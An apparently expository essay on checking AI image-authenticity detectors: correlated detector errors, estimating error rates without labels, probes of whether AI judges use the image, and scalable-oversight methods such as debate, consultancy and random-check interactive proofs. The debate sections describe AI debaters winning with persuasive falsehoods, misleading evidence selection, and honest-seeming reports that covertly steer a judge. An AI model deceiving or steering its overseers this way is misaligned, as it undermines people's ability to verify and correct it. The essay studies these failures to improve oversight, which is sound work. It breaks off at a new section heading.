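Fluri and colleagues make the same point about their own method, and one of their experiments shows that passing one check is little evidence of passing the others. They asked GPT-4 for the probabilities of future events. When they told it to consider each question together with its opposite, the share of questions where the two probabilities seriously clashed fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But the share where it gave seriously different answers to rewordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Similarly, a vendor who trains a detector to pass a well-known check may not have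 fixed any of its other problems.

### Estimating error rates from two machines

A second detector can replace the re-saved copy. If two detectors judge the same pictures, $d$ is the share on which they disagree and $b$ is the share on which both are wrong. Agreement is reassuring only if $b$ is small. The tester still can't observe $b$ directly, but can calculate it with a further assumption.

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to estimate the error rates of two medical tests when nobody knows which patients are ill. They apply both tests to everyone in two populations with different base rates of illness. In each population, the results fall into four groups: both tests positive, only the first, only the second, or neither. The four shares add up to 100%, so each population gives three independent numbers, or six in total. There are also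 six unknowns, namely the two base rates and each test's sensitivity and false-positive rate.

Suppose a picture agency runs detectors A and B on 10,000 pictures that readers reported as suspicious and on 10,000 routine submissions. It gets these counts.

| | Both flag | Only A flags | Only B flags | Neither flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported pictures | 4,340 | 1,260 | 860 | 3,540 |
| Routine pictures | 765 | 585 | 935 | 7,715 |

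One would expect these counts if 60% of the reported pictures and 10% of the routine ones were fake, A caught 90% of fakes and wrongly flagged 5% of genuine pictures, and B caught 80% and wrongly flagged 10%. For example, among the reported pictures, A and B would both flag 4,320 of the 6,000 fakes and 20 of the 4,000 genuine ones, for a total of 4,340. The agency doesn't know these rates in advance, but it can recover all of them.

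Detector A flags 56% of the reported pictures and 13.5% of the routine ones, while detector B flags 52% and 17%. If they flagged pictures independently within each group, both would flag 0.56 × 0.52, or 29.12%, of the reported pictures. Both flag 43.4%, an excess of 14.28 percentage points. For routine pictures, the expected overlap is 0.135 × 0.17, or 2.295%, and the observed overlap is 7.65%, an excess of 5.355 percentage points.

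If the detectors make their mistakes independently, this excess has only one source, which is that both tend to flag fakes. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the base rates, and let $k_A$ and $k_B$ be each detector's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate. Then the excess in collection $g$ is $\theta_g(1-\theta_g)\,k_A k_B$. The difference between A's two flag rates, 0.425, equals $(\theta_1-\theta_2)\,k_A$, and the difference between B's, 0.35, equals $(\theta_1-\theta_2)\,k_B$. Dividing the excess by the product of these differences removes $k_A$ and $k_B$:

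$$\frac{\theta_1(1-\theta_1)}{(\theta_1-\theta_2)^2} = \frac{0.1428}{0.425 \times 0.35} = 0.96, \qquad \frac{\theta_2(1-\theta_2)}{(\theta_1-\theta_2)^2} = \frac{0.05355}{0.425 \times 0.35} = 0.36.$$

Base rates of 60% and 10% solve both equations, so $k_A$ is 0.425 / 0.5, or 0.85. A flags 13.5% of routine pictures, which must equal its false-positive rate plus 10% of 0.85, so its false-positive rate is 5%. Adding $k_A$ to that gives a sensitivity of 90%. The same steps give B a false-positive rate of 10% and a sensitivity of 80%.

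Base rates of 40% and 90% also solve the equations, but in this mirror-image solution both detectors flag genuine pictures more often than fakes. The agency can reject this solution if it has any reason to think the detectors do better than guessing.

Hui and Walter tested the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using data from a school district and a sanatorium. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%. The estimates agree well with these rates, but the patients came from the same study as the sanatorium data, and their results could be used to check only the rate of missed cases, not false positives.

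Besides different base rates, *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists two assumptions the method needs, that each test has the same error rates in both populations and that the tests err independently given the true condition. The first assumption is doubtful for the picture agency, because reported pictures may have been compressed more or come from newer generators. The agency would do better to split one stream of pictures into groups that were handled the same way but probably contain different shares of fakes, such as pictures from new contributors and pictures from established ones.

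Independence is harder to secure. Hui and Walter thought it reasonable to assume independence for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test. Their own example hardly fits that description, since both tests look for a reaction in the skin. Later researchers have been stricter. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, which concerns a disease of sheep and goats, adds terms for the errors shared by two of its laboratory tests, because both measure the same biological process. *Determination of the Diagnostic Performance of Laboratory Tests*, a study of COVID-19 tests in three populations, also adds terms for shared errors. Three populations supply nine numbers for seven unknowns, which leaves room for two such terms, while two populations leave room for none.

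### What correlated errors do

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact formula for how often two machines are wrong together. If their error rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the joint error rate is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

A correlation of 0 means that an error by one machine does not change the chance that the other errs, and a correlation of 1 means that they err on exactly the same items. If two detectors each wrongly flag 5% of genuine pictures and their errors are independent, both flag the same 0.25% of genuine pictures. If their errors correlate at 0.5, that share rises to 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.0475, or 2.6%, which is more than ten times as high.

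This makes a second flag much weaker evidence. Suppose each detector also catches 90% of fakes, and 1% of all pictures are fake. One flag raises the chance that a picture is fake from 1% to 15%. Two flags raise it to 77% if the detectors' errors are independent, but only to 25% if the errors correlate at 0.5 on both fakes and genuine pictures. An editor who wrongly assumes the errors are independent would be far too confident that the picture is fake.

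Correlated errors also bias the Hui-Walter method's estimates. Suppose the picture agency's detectors have the same error rates as before, but their false positives correlate at 0.5. The same calculation now puts A's false-positive rate at 0.3% instead of the true 5%, and B's at 6.2% instead of 10%. It also estimates the share of fakes among routine pictures at 15% rather than 10%, because it counts real pictures as fakes when both detectors flag them. With six numbers and six unknowns, the solution still fits the counts perfectly, so the agency could not detect the problem from them.

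Two unrelated detectors can still make correlated errors, because some pictures are hard for every detector. Suppose 10% of genuine pictures have been heavily compressed, and each detector wrongly flags 41% of those and 1% of the rest, or 5% overall. Even if the detectors err independently within each group, both wrongly flag 1.7% of genuine pictures, and their errors correlate at about 0.3 overall. Using a detector from another company wouldn't help much with pictures like these.

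An organization can measure how often two detectors make the same mistakes by testing both on items whose answers are known. Suppose each detector has a 5% false positive rate. On 1,000 genuine pictures, they would both be wrong on two or three if their errors were independent, and on about 26 if their errors had a correlation of 0.5, so the difference is easy to see.

### How much AI models' errors overlap

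Researchers have measured shared errors mostly in language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, while random choice would give one third. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, while random choice would give 13%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

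These percentages don't apply directly to authenticity verdicts. A real-or-fake question has only one wrong answer, so two machines that are both wrong always agree. The relevant figure is how often both are wrong on the same item, which several studies from 2026 measure.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine AI models judge the same items and found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of any two. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would be worth as much:

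$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho} = \frac{9}{1+8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2.$$

All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), where independent errors would have produced less than one. The average correlation can understate how often models all fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found average correlations of 0.46 and 0.38 among 15 leading models on two sets of questions, and all 15 failed together on about 3% of the questions in each. To get that many joint failures from a standard statistical model, the correlations would have to be 0.88 and 0.64. Those two figures are rough because they are based on only 16 and 6 joint failures.

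Forecasting errors may overlap even more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

Voting doesn't remove errors that most of the voters share. On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but nobody could have known which model to believe.

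Kim and colleagues found that models share more errors when they come from the same company or have the same design. More accurate models also share more errors, even across companies and designs, so choosing two excellent models from different companies doesn't guarantee independent verdicts. Gorbett and colleagues measured how much changing the model family helps, using simple classifiers that read 15 models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly. Differences in accuracy between models mattered as much as the correlation, so a more accurate second model may be a better choice than one that differs more from the first.

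### Shared errors among image detectors

Authenticity detectors also share errors. Of the 600 fakes that Yu and colleagues collected, 94 got past all ten purpose-built visual detectors. If the detectors' errors had been independent, only about 23 would have got through, given how many fakes each detector missed. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general-purpose model, caught 45 of the 94, and the visual detector B-Free caught 79 fakes that Gemini had missed. But 96 fakes fooled at least three quarters of the systems in each of the three groups tested, which were visual detectors, general-purpose models and models specialized in forensics.

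Flagging a picture whenever either of two systems flags it combines their false positives as well as their correct detections. When Yu and colleagues paired visual detectors with general-purpose models in this way, only 35 of 80 pairs had a higher balanced accuracy than the general-purpose model alone.

Requiring two systems to agree has the opposite effect. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (Ali, 2026) tested this with four detectors and OpenAI's watermark checker on 200 AI-made and 200 genuine images.

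| Rule | Fakes caught | Genuine images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five flags it | 98% | 28% |
| At least two flag it | 91.5% | 2% |
| At least three flag it | 69% | 0% |
| The commercial detector Hive alone | 84% | 0% |

Hive alone wrongly flagged no images, so someone who mainly wants to avoid false accusations would have done at least as well here with Hive as with the rule of two. In a larger test with 4,000 images and only the three open detectors, requiring two flags instead of one cut false positives from 20.7% to 1.7%, but also cut the share of fakes caught from 95.7% to 69.5%.

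Ali found that the correlation between the fakes caught by any two systems was at most 0.35. The false positives overlapped less. In the larger test, two detectors produced nearly all of them. The counts imply that both wrongly flagged about 33 of the same genuine images, compared with the 18 expected if their errors were independent, which is a correlation of only about 0.09. This is encouraging, but the test was narrow. All the fakes came from a single generator in April 2026, and all the genuine images were Flickr uploads from 2004 to early 2014. The overlap could be much larger on recent, heavily compressed phone photographs.

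The number of detectors in a product is also a poor guide to how independent they are. In Singh and colleagues' system, three of the five scores came from versions of one detector that prepare images in the same way. When an image had an odd shape that this preparation couldn't handle, all three failed. The researchers recommend giving no verdict unless detectors of at least two different designs have returned scores.

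### Finding shared errors without labels

Contradictions can also prove that two machines make the same error. Gorbett and colleagues asked two models about a claim and its opposite in separate questions, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one. If both models accept both, they share an error, and the tester can count it without knowing which number is larger.

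The count is only a minimum for shared errors. Suppose that on 100 pairs of claims, both models accept the false claim 10 times, and in six of those cases they also accept the true one. The tester can prove six shared errors. In the other four cases, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, which the tester cannot distinguish from agreement on the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues ran this test on four datasets and corrected for the models' tendency to say yes. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair accepted were false, but contradictions could prove only 2% to 11%. On the fourth, which includes the number comparisons, less than 3% were false.

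An overseer could run this test on a chatbot with the claims "this photograph is genuine" and "this photograph was made or altered with AI". The test would miss all of an ordinary detector's errors, because the detector returns a single verdict and so never accepts both claims.

### Does an AI judge use the image at all?

Some organizations have a general-purpose model explain why a picture seems fake. The explanation may sound convincing even if the model has mostly relied on the text that came with the picture. Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, showed models 499 pictures of scenes that defy common sense, each with a sentence that falsely described the scene as normal. GPT-5.1 answered 7.9% of questions about the pictures correctly. It got 84.2% right when it was first asked to describe the picture without the sentence, then asked in a separate request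 to weigh that description against the sentence.

The two-step procedure doesn't help every model. Another model, Qwen3-Instruct, did worse with it (68.0%) than when it saw the picture and the false sentence together (77.8%). When GPT-4o wrote the false sentences instead of Gemini, GPT-5.1 scored 68% without the procedure, though on a smaller set of pictures. Text can also help a model reach the right verdict. In one of Yu and colleagues' cases, GPT-5.6-sol questioned a fake celebration picture because the caption placed the players at a particular cricket final, but accepted the same picture without the caption. So if a verdict depends on whether the model sees the caption, one of the two verdicts is wrong, but it may be the one given without the caption.

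A more direct test is to change the picture and leave the text alone. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, did this with nine AI judges, meaning models that grade what other models write about images. Suppose a text says that a bar in a chart stands at 40 when the chart shows 30. The judge should mark the text as wrong. The researchers then edit the chart so that the bar does stand at 40, keep the text as it was, and ask again. A judge that uses the image should change its verdict. They also re-save the original image without changing its content, which should make no difference, and calculate

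$$\text{edit score} = \text{share of verdicts changed by the edit} - \text{share changed by re-saving}.$$

A judge that ignores the image scores 0, and one that follows it perfectly scores 1.

However, a low edit score may mean that the judge ignores images, or that it uses them but failed to detect this particular edit, perhaps because the change was too subtle. An auditor can't tell which from the score alone, and treating every low score as proof that the judge ignores images will lead to false alarms and the rejection of usable judges.

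Khanbayov and Kurban therefore add a second probe that leaves the image unedited. They give the judge the chart with two versions of the text, one correct and one with a visual error, and record how often it grades the correct version higher. The two versions are equally plausible as writing, so a judge that can't see the chart should grade the correct one higher at most half the time. A judge that does clearly better must be using the image, whatever its edit score. The table gives each judge's average over four sets of questions.

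| Judge | Edit score | Correct text preferred, unedited image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 0.70 | 87% |
| VisualPRM-8B | 0.57 | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.49 | 63% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.46 | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 65% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.32 | 64% |
| InternVL3 | 0.21 | 64% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 0.20 | 50% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | −0.01 | 48% |

InternVL3 and Claude-Sonnet-4.5 have nearly the same edit score, but only InternVL3 did better than chance on the unedited images. In six of the 36 combinations of nine judges and four question sets, the edit score was below 0.20 even though the judge preferred the correct text more than half the time. The researchers count these six as certified false alarms.

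The clearest case is Llama-3.2-Vision on a set of 22 science questions. It preferred the correct text every time, which a guesser would manage about once in four million attempts, but its edit score was 0.00. The researchers found a likely reason in their scoring method. The edit score counts only changes from one verdict to the other, so it misses a grade that moves without crossing the threshold. The result also doesn't show that the judge is reliable in general, since its average over all four sets was no better than guessing.

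The word "certified" is too strong for some of the other cases. The researchers give no margins of error for the second probe, and two of the four sets had only 16 and 22 questions. When they ran five of the judges without any image, the results were statistically consistent with 50%, but one reached 64%, either by chance or because the texts contained clues to the answer. A judge that prefers the correct text 55% of the time on such a small set may not be using the image.

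Blanking out the image is a poor substitute for either probe. The four commercial general-purpose judges changed 77% of their verdicts when the image was blank but only 57% when it was replaced with an unrelated image, so they seem to react partly to whether there is an image, not only to what it shows. A second judge may not help either. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) gives examples in which three separately trained models confidently reached the same wrong answer while ignoring the image. These examples were chosen because they show this failure, so they don't show how common it is.

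Someone who relies on AI explanations of authenticity can use the second probe almost unchanged. If a model's explanations often include the claim that a shadow falls the wrong way, the tester can show it ordinary photographs, each with one true and one false description of the shadows, and count how often it picks the true one. The edit test is less suitable because editing a genuine photograph makes it an altered one, so the verdict should change even if the model didn't use the shadow to reach it.

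## Debate before a judge who cannot see the evidence

A model that explains why a picture looks fake can be wrong in ways its reader cannot notice. Some researchers in scalable oversight propose debate, in which two models defend opposing answers before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. Researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues alone and the judge questions it.

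Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, base the method on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose a debater states how many primes there are below a billion. The judge can't count them, but the opponent can ask for separate counts for the lower and upper halves. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong, and the opponent points to it. After about 30 halvings, the debaters disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

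### The digit experiment

Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognize a digit from a few bright pixels chosen at random. With six pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time.

In the debate, two programs saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, which it had to name at the start. They took turns revealing bright pixels, three each, and the judge then chose whichever of the two digits fitted the six pixels better. The researchers repeated the debate for each image with all nine possible false digits, and counted the judge as right only if the true digit won all nine debates. The judge was right on 88.9% of the images.

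| Pixels shown | Random pixels | Debate, liar can change the lie | Debate, liar names the lie first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Part of the rise from 59.4% to 88.9% occurred because the judge had the easier task of choosing between two digits instead of ten. When the liar could change the lie during the game, the judge chose among all ten digits, and any wrong choice counted as a win for the liar. The result from that version, 74.4%, is the fairer comparison with 59.4% and is still a gain of 15 percentage points.

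Each program could pick misleading pixels, but neither could lie about a pixel's value, because the judge saw the real values from the image. Irving and colleagues say debate works only if the revealed evidence cannot be a lie. Otherwise, they write, it would be like debating whether a coin landed heads or tails when nobody ever shows the coin.

Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 can pass for an 8 because much of its outline fits inside an 8. An honest debater could have refuted this by showing a dark pixel where an 8 needs a stroke, but the rules allowed only bright pixels. In a dispute over a photograph, a similar rule would let debaters point to a shadow but not show that one is missing.

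A debater may not need to reveal much of the evidence. In another game that the researchers tried informally, two people saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, argued about it in words, and could each show the judge one pixel. If one said a spot was the cat's green eye, the other had to explain the green some other way, perhaps as a blade of grass. The honest player could answer that grass would continue above and below that spot. Lying was extremely difficult, because a player who lied about a color could lose the game once the opponent revealed that pixel.

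### How much the opponent contributes

The digit experiment had no consultancy condition, so it can't show how much of the gain came from having an opponent. A later version of the game, played on digits, clothing and small color photographs, compared debate with consultancy. The judge saw four of an image's 36 squares. A lone consultant could find squares that misled a judge trained only on random squares. The consultant's answers were right 3 to 23 percentage points less often when it searched all the options than when it showed squares at random.

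Debate prevented most of this loss, but it was never more than about three points better than a method with no debaters, which averaged the judge's output over every possible choice of squares. When the experimenters trained the judge on the squares that the debaters or the consultant chose, debate no longer had a meaningful advantage. On digits, a judge that saw only the squares was right 96% of the time with a consultant and at most 92% with debaters. The opponent seems to have helped mainly by protecting a judge that had not learned how selected evidence can mislead. Most people who receive an AI's explanation of a suspicious picture probably have not learned this either.

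Earlier experiments with language models also gave mixed results. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared the methods on nine sets of questions. In three of them, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not, and a tool confirmed that their quotations appeared in it. Debate made most of the judges more accurate than they were without the article, though less accurate than when they read it themselves. On questions with no hidden article, such as mathematics and science problems, debate gave weak judges little or no advantage over answering alone.

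Debate beat consultancy on every set of questions, but Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline because they made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. When the consultant instead chose which answer to argue for, the judge was equally convinced whether that answer was right or wrong.

Debate helped when the judge did not have the article, and someone who relies on a detector is in much the same position. But the judge in that experiment also had a tool for checking quotations.

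### When the judge has only descriptions

*Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025) tested debate about images without any such tool. Four small models that can read images answered questions about pictures, charts and diagrams. Whenever two of them disagreed, they debated for two rounds, each defending its own answer. The judge was a larger model that can read only text, so it received the question, the arguments and each debater's description of the image.

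| Model | Its own answers on disputed items | Judge after debate | Judge after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 60.5% | 59.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 58.6% | 55.3% |
| Molmo-D | 37.7% | 58.7% | 51.7% |
| Molmo-O | 30.7% | 59.3% | 46.5% |

Much of the rise from 30.7% to 59.3% for the weakest model, Molmo-O, could come from replacing its answers with better ones from its opponents. Many of the questions were yes-or-no, so if one model was wrong, the other was right. If every question had been yes-or-no, someone who always rejected Molmo-O's answer would have scored 69.3% without reading the debate.

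With the strongest model, which is a better test, debate raised accuracy from 55.0% to 60.5%. This suggests that a judge who can't see an image can learn something from an argument about it. Consultancy did nearly as well, at 59.9%. When one debater was much better than the other, the judge's verdicts could be less accurate than the better model's own answers.

Without the image, the judge could assess only whether an argument was relevant, plausible and consistent with the debater's own description. It could catch a model that contradicted itself, but an invented description with no contradictions would pass. Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge that an eloquent model with a false description can mislead the judge. Their debaters defended their own answers, so the errors were ordinary mistakes, not deliberate deception. Because the models debated only when they disagreed, the judge never saw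 errors that both models shared.

### Persuasive falsehoods

Critics of debate worry that the more persuasive side will win even if it is wrong. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this on people. The topics were ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Because people tend to judge arguments by what they already believe, the researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false general belief about the topic.

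Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, or from 38 to 53 correct answers among 92 people. With a consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. If the 92 people who saw a debate had each tossed a coin instead, they would have got 53 or more right about 9% of the time. So debate corrected some false beliefs, but it is unclear whether people ended up doing better than guessing. Combining several people's votes, with some counting more than others, worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

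Results for AI judges varied by model. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. In panels of similar judges who discussed a debate, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. The opposite happened in panels of dissimilar judges.

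Seeing the image doesn't fully protect an AI judge either. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) describes a model that, when asked directly, correctly said that a certain name couldn't be determined from the picture, but when it judged other models' answers, it was misled by the more informative one. Making the answers the same length doesn't solve this. In a dispute over authenticity, a debater who names a generator and explains how someone used it may beat one who correctly says that the evidence is too weak to tell.

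Irving and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They suggest instructing the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. They also suggest using several judges, choosing people who judge well, and finding out which kinds of questions people can't judge reliably. An organization can find this out by running debates about pictures whose origin it knows and counting how often its staff choose the right side.

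A stronger debater may help the judge by finding better evidence, but may also tell more convincing lies. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games. For a given skill gap between overseer and system, debate succeeded most often, but all four methods succeeded less often as the system became stronger. Even if debate works well with today's models, it therefore needs to be tested again when the models change.

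### Honest debaters who steer the judge

A debate can also reach the right verdict and still mislead. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can prove the bridge is unsafe while choosing evidence that hints at neglected maintenance, which is not the question under debate. Similarly, a debater could correctly show that someone altered a photograph of an arrest while selecting details that suggest a particular agency did it.

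Holland and colleagues analyze this in a formal debate where a debater reports a probability at each of many steps. A random draw then records a 1 with that probability and a 0 otherwise. Suppose the true probability is always 50%, but the debater reports 51% to hint at one hidden conclusion and 49% to hint at another. Each report is too close to the truth for the opponent to win a challenge. Over 10,000 steps, however, the record will contain about 5,100 ones in the first case and 4,900 in the second, with a standard deviation of about 50. Someone who counted the ones could tell about 98% of the time which conclusion the debater favored.

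As a partial remedy, the researchers let the opponent challenge the average error over a series of recent steps. Random errors tend to cancel out in an average, while a steady push in one direction remains. Averaging over 100 steps can reveal a push one tenth as large as before, but it gives the judge more work. The check doesn't stop a debater from steering in other ways.

The result is theoretical and concerns how much information the record carries, not whether anyone's beliefs change. It is still a reason for a newsroom to write down the question before a debate begins. If the question was whether someone altered the photograph, the verdict should not cover who did it, even if the evidence seemed to strongly implicate someone.

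### Random checks by a person who makes mistakes

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, propose a way to keep persuasion out of the decision. They base it on interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier. Here the prover is a language model and the verifier is a person with limited time. The language model may argue at any length, but only passed checks count toward acceptance, and a single failed check means rejection.

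Suppose a language model tells a picture editor that all 20 photographs from a contributor match original camera files. The editor lists the photographs before the conversation starts, so the model can't change the list. The editor then draws one at random, asks for its original file and compares the two. If one of the 20 has no matching original, each draw has a 1 in 20 chance of finding it, whatever the model says.

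If $k$ of $J$ items are false and the editor draws from the full list each time, the chance that $n$ checks all miss them is

$$\left(1-\frac{k}{J}\right)^n.$$

If one of the 20 items is false, the chance that $n$ checks all pass is $0.95^n$, so the editor needs 59 passed checks to bring it down to 5%. An error-free test needs the same number to show an error rate below 5%. If four items are false, the chance is $0.8^n$, and 14 checks are enough. Since the editor doesn't know how many items are false, they need to plan for 59 checks to guard against a single one.

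For a list this short, the editor would do better to cross off each photograph after checking it. Nineteen checks would cut the risk of missing one false item to 5%, and 20 would eliminate that risk. Random draws are more useful for long lists, because the number of checks depends on the share of false items, not the length of the list. If a fifth of an archive of 20,000 photographs had no originals, 14 draws would be enough to find one with 95% confidence.

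People also make mistakes when comparing files. Let $q$ be the chance that a false claim passes one check when the person makes no mistake, and $c$ the chance that the person carries out the check correctly. Then the false claim passes with a probability of at most

$$\bar q = 1 - c(1-q).$$

Mistakes can also hurt honest contributors, because a true claim has to pass every check. If the language model always supplies the right file, a true claim has at least a $c^n$ chance of being accepted after $n$ checks. In the table, the risk of accepting a false claim is fixed at 5%.

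| Checks done correctly | Checks needed, 1 false of 20 | True claim accepted, at least | Checks needed, 4 false of 20 | True claim accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59 | 100% | 14 | 100% |
| 99.9% | 59 | 94% | 14 | 99% |
| 99% | 60 | 55% | 14 | 87% |
| 90% | 66 | 0.1% | 16 | 19% |

These guarantees cover the worst case, in which every mistake makes a good photograph fail. Real results would usually be better, but someone who gets one comparison in a hundred wrong still can't rely on a long series of checks to clear an honest contributor. Checking every comparison twice would help, but it would take longer.

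An editor may also want to follow up on something suspicious instead of drawing at random. Zhang and colleagues allow this if some of the checks remain random. If a coin toss decides whether each check is a random draw or a question of the editor's choice, the editor needs 119 passed checks instead of 59 to guard against one false item in 20, assuming no mistakes. The chosen questions may well find a problem sooner, but they don't count toward the guarantee. The researchers give the example of a conference schedule with 100 requirements and a checker who is right 90% of the time. The organizer needs more than 300 checks but has time for only 20.

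Splitting a task into small checks can still be safer than checking everything at once. In an example with assumed error rates, a person who multiplies two matrices directly is right 93.8% of the time, so a false result could get through up to 6.2% of the time. Five short random checks that take the same total effort lower that limit to 3.3%.

Nobody has tested the method with people. The researchers ran simulations in which one language model questioned another, but the questioner chose its own questions and made no random checks. When the answering model deliberately defended wrong answers to hard science questions, the questioner accepted 6% to 9% of them. On a harder exam, where the answering model tried to answer correctly, the same questioner accepted 32% of its wrong answers without change and only 25% of its right ones. A questioner that doesn't understand a subject can evidently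 ask many questions and still fail to tell right answers from wrong ones.

### What a debate about a photograph could settle

The judge in the digit game could not see most of the pixels. Someone looking at a suspicious photograph can usually see every pixel in it but doesn't know how the image was made, so the debaters need facts other than pixels that the judge can check.

| What a debater could reveal | How the judge could check it | What it leaves open |
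|---|---|---|
| The camera's original file | Compare it with the published picture | Whether the camera photographed a real scene or a screen |
| An earlier copy of the picture | Find the dated copy in an archive | Whether that copy is genuine |
| A shadow that falls the wrong way | Draw lines from objects through their shadows | Whether there was a second light |
| The location | Compare the buildings with maps and other photographs | Whether the event happened there |
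| A watermark result | Upload the same file again | Whether the decoder is right |

Debate could help the judge know where to look. An editor might never think to examine the shadow under a parked car, but once a debater points to it, the editor can draw the lines with a ruler. If the opponent answers that a street lamp cast the shadow, the editor can look for the lamp in other photographs of the street. The argument then depends on evidence outside the debate, much as the argument about the cat's eye depended on a pixel.

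Most of these facts are weak evidence on their own. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. They also warn that people often struggle to judge arguments that combine probabilities.

The random checks have another limitation when the claim is that a single photograph is genuine. In the conference example, every schedule with a conflict breaks at least one requirement because the list of requirements is complete, but no complete list exists for photographs. A skilled forger can use a real street, correct shadows and a plausible date, and the picture will pass every check on the editor's list. Zhang and colleagues also point out that checking a source doesn't show that the source is correct. An original file is good evidence only if the contributor couldn't easily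 have forged it.

Sometimes the only evidence is a faint statistical trace spread over the whole picture. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) analyzes a simple model that helps explain why such evidence is difficult to debate. In the model, each debater truthfully reveals one feature of the world per round. If the answer depends on no more features than there are rounds, the judge reaches the truth, because the honest debater can reveal all of them without help. If it depends on more, the judge can end up far from the truth.

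Suppose software divides a picture into 10,000 small patches, and a certain noise pattern appears in 55% of them if the picture is AI-made and in 45% if it is genuine. Over ten rounds, one debater reveals ten patches with the pattern and the other reveals ten without it. The judge sees ten patches of each kind whether the picture is fake or genuine. A random sample would be more useful, but it would need about 270 patches for the majority to match the correct verdict 95% of the time.

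The halving method from the prime number example avoids this limit. One debater states how many of the 10,000 patches have the pattern, and the opponent disputes the count for one half. After about 14 halvings, they disagree about a single patch, which software can measure. The judge can learn the true count without examining the whole picture.

Anyone with the file and the formula can compute the count. But the judge needs to know how often pictures with that count turn out to be fake, and the picture alone isn't enough to determine that. The same is true of a detector's score. Two models could argue about what a score of 0.98 means, but only tests on similar pictures known to be real or fake would settle it.

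A debate about a faint trace should therefore turn to the detector's test record, which people can check. Suppose a vendor says it tested the detector on 2,000 photographs of known origin. The editor can draw 59 at random and ask for the evidence of origin and the recorded score for each. If at least 5% of the records are false, the editor has at least a 95% chance of drawing at least one false record. If the vendor refuses to show the records, or if the test pictures were nothing like the one in dispute, the editor should treat the question as unsettled, even if one side argued much better than the other.

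## Training on cases people can label and trusting the result on cases they cannot

A detector's test record covers only items whose origin somebody could establish. Suppose a picture agency can trace 4,000 of its 10,000 pictures, and its detector is wrong on 80 of those, or 2%. The detector could be right about all of the other 6,000 or wrong about all of them, so its overall error rate could be anywhere from 0.8% to 60.8%. If the agency had drawn the 4,000 at random and managed to trace every one, the error rate for the rest would probably be close to 2%. But traceable pictures tend to be the widely published ones and the clumsier fakes.

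To trust the detector on the other 6,000, the agency needs some reason to think the detector learned a rule that also holds for them. Researchers in scalable oversight face the same problem with systems more capable than their supervisors.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

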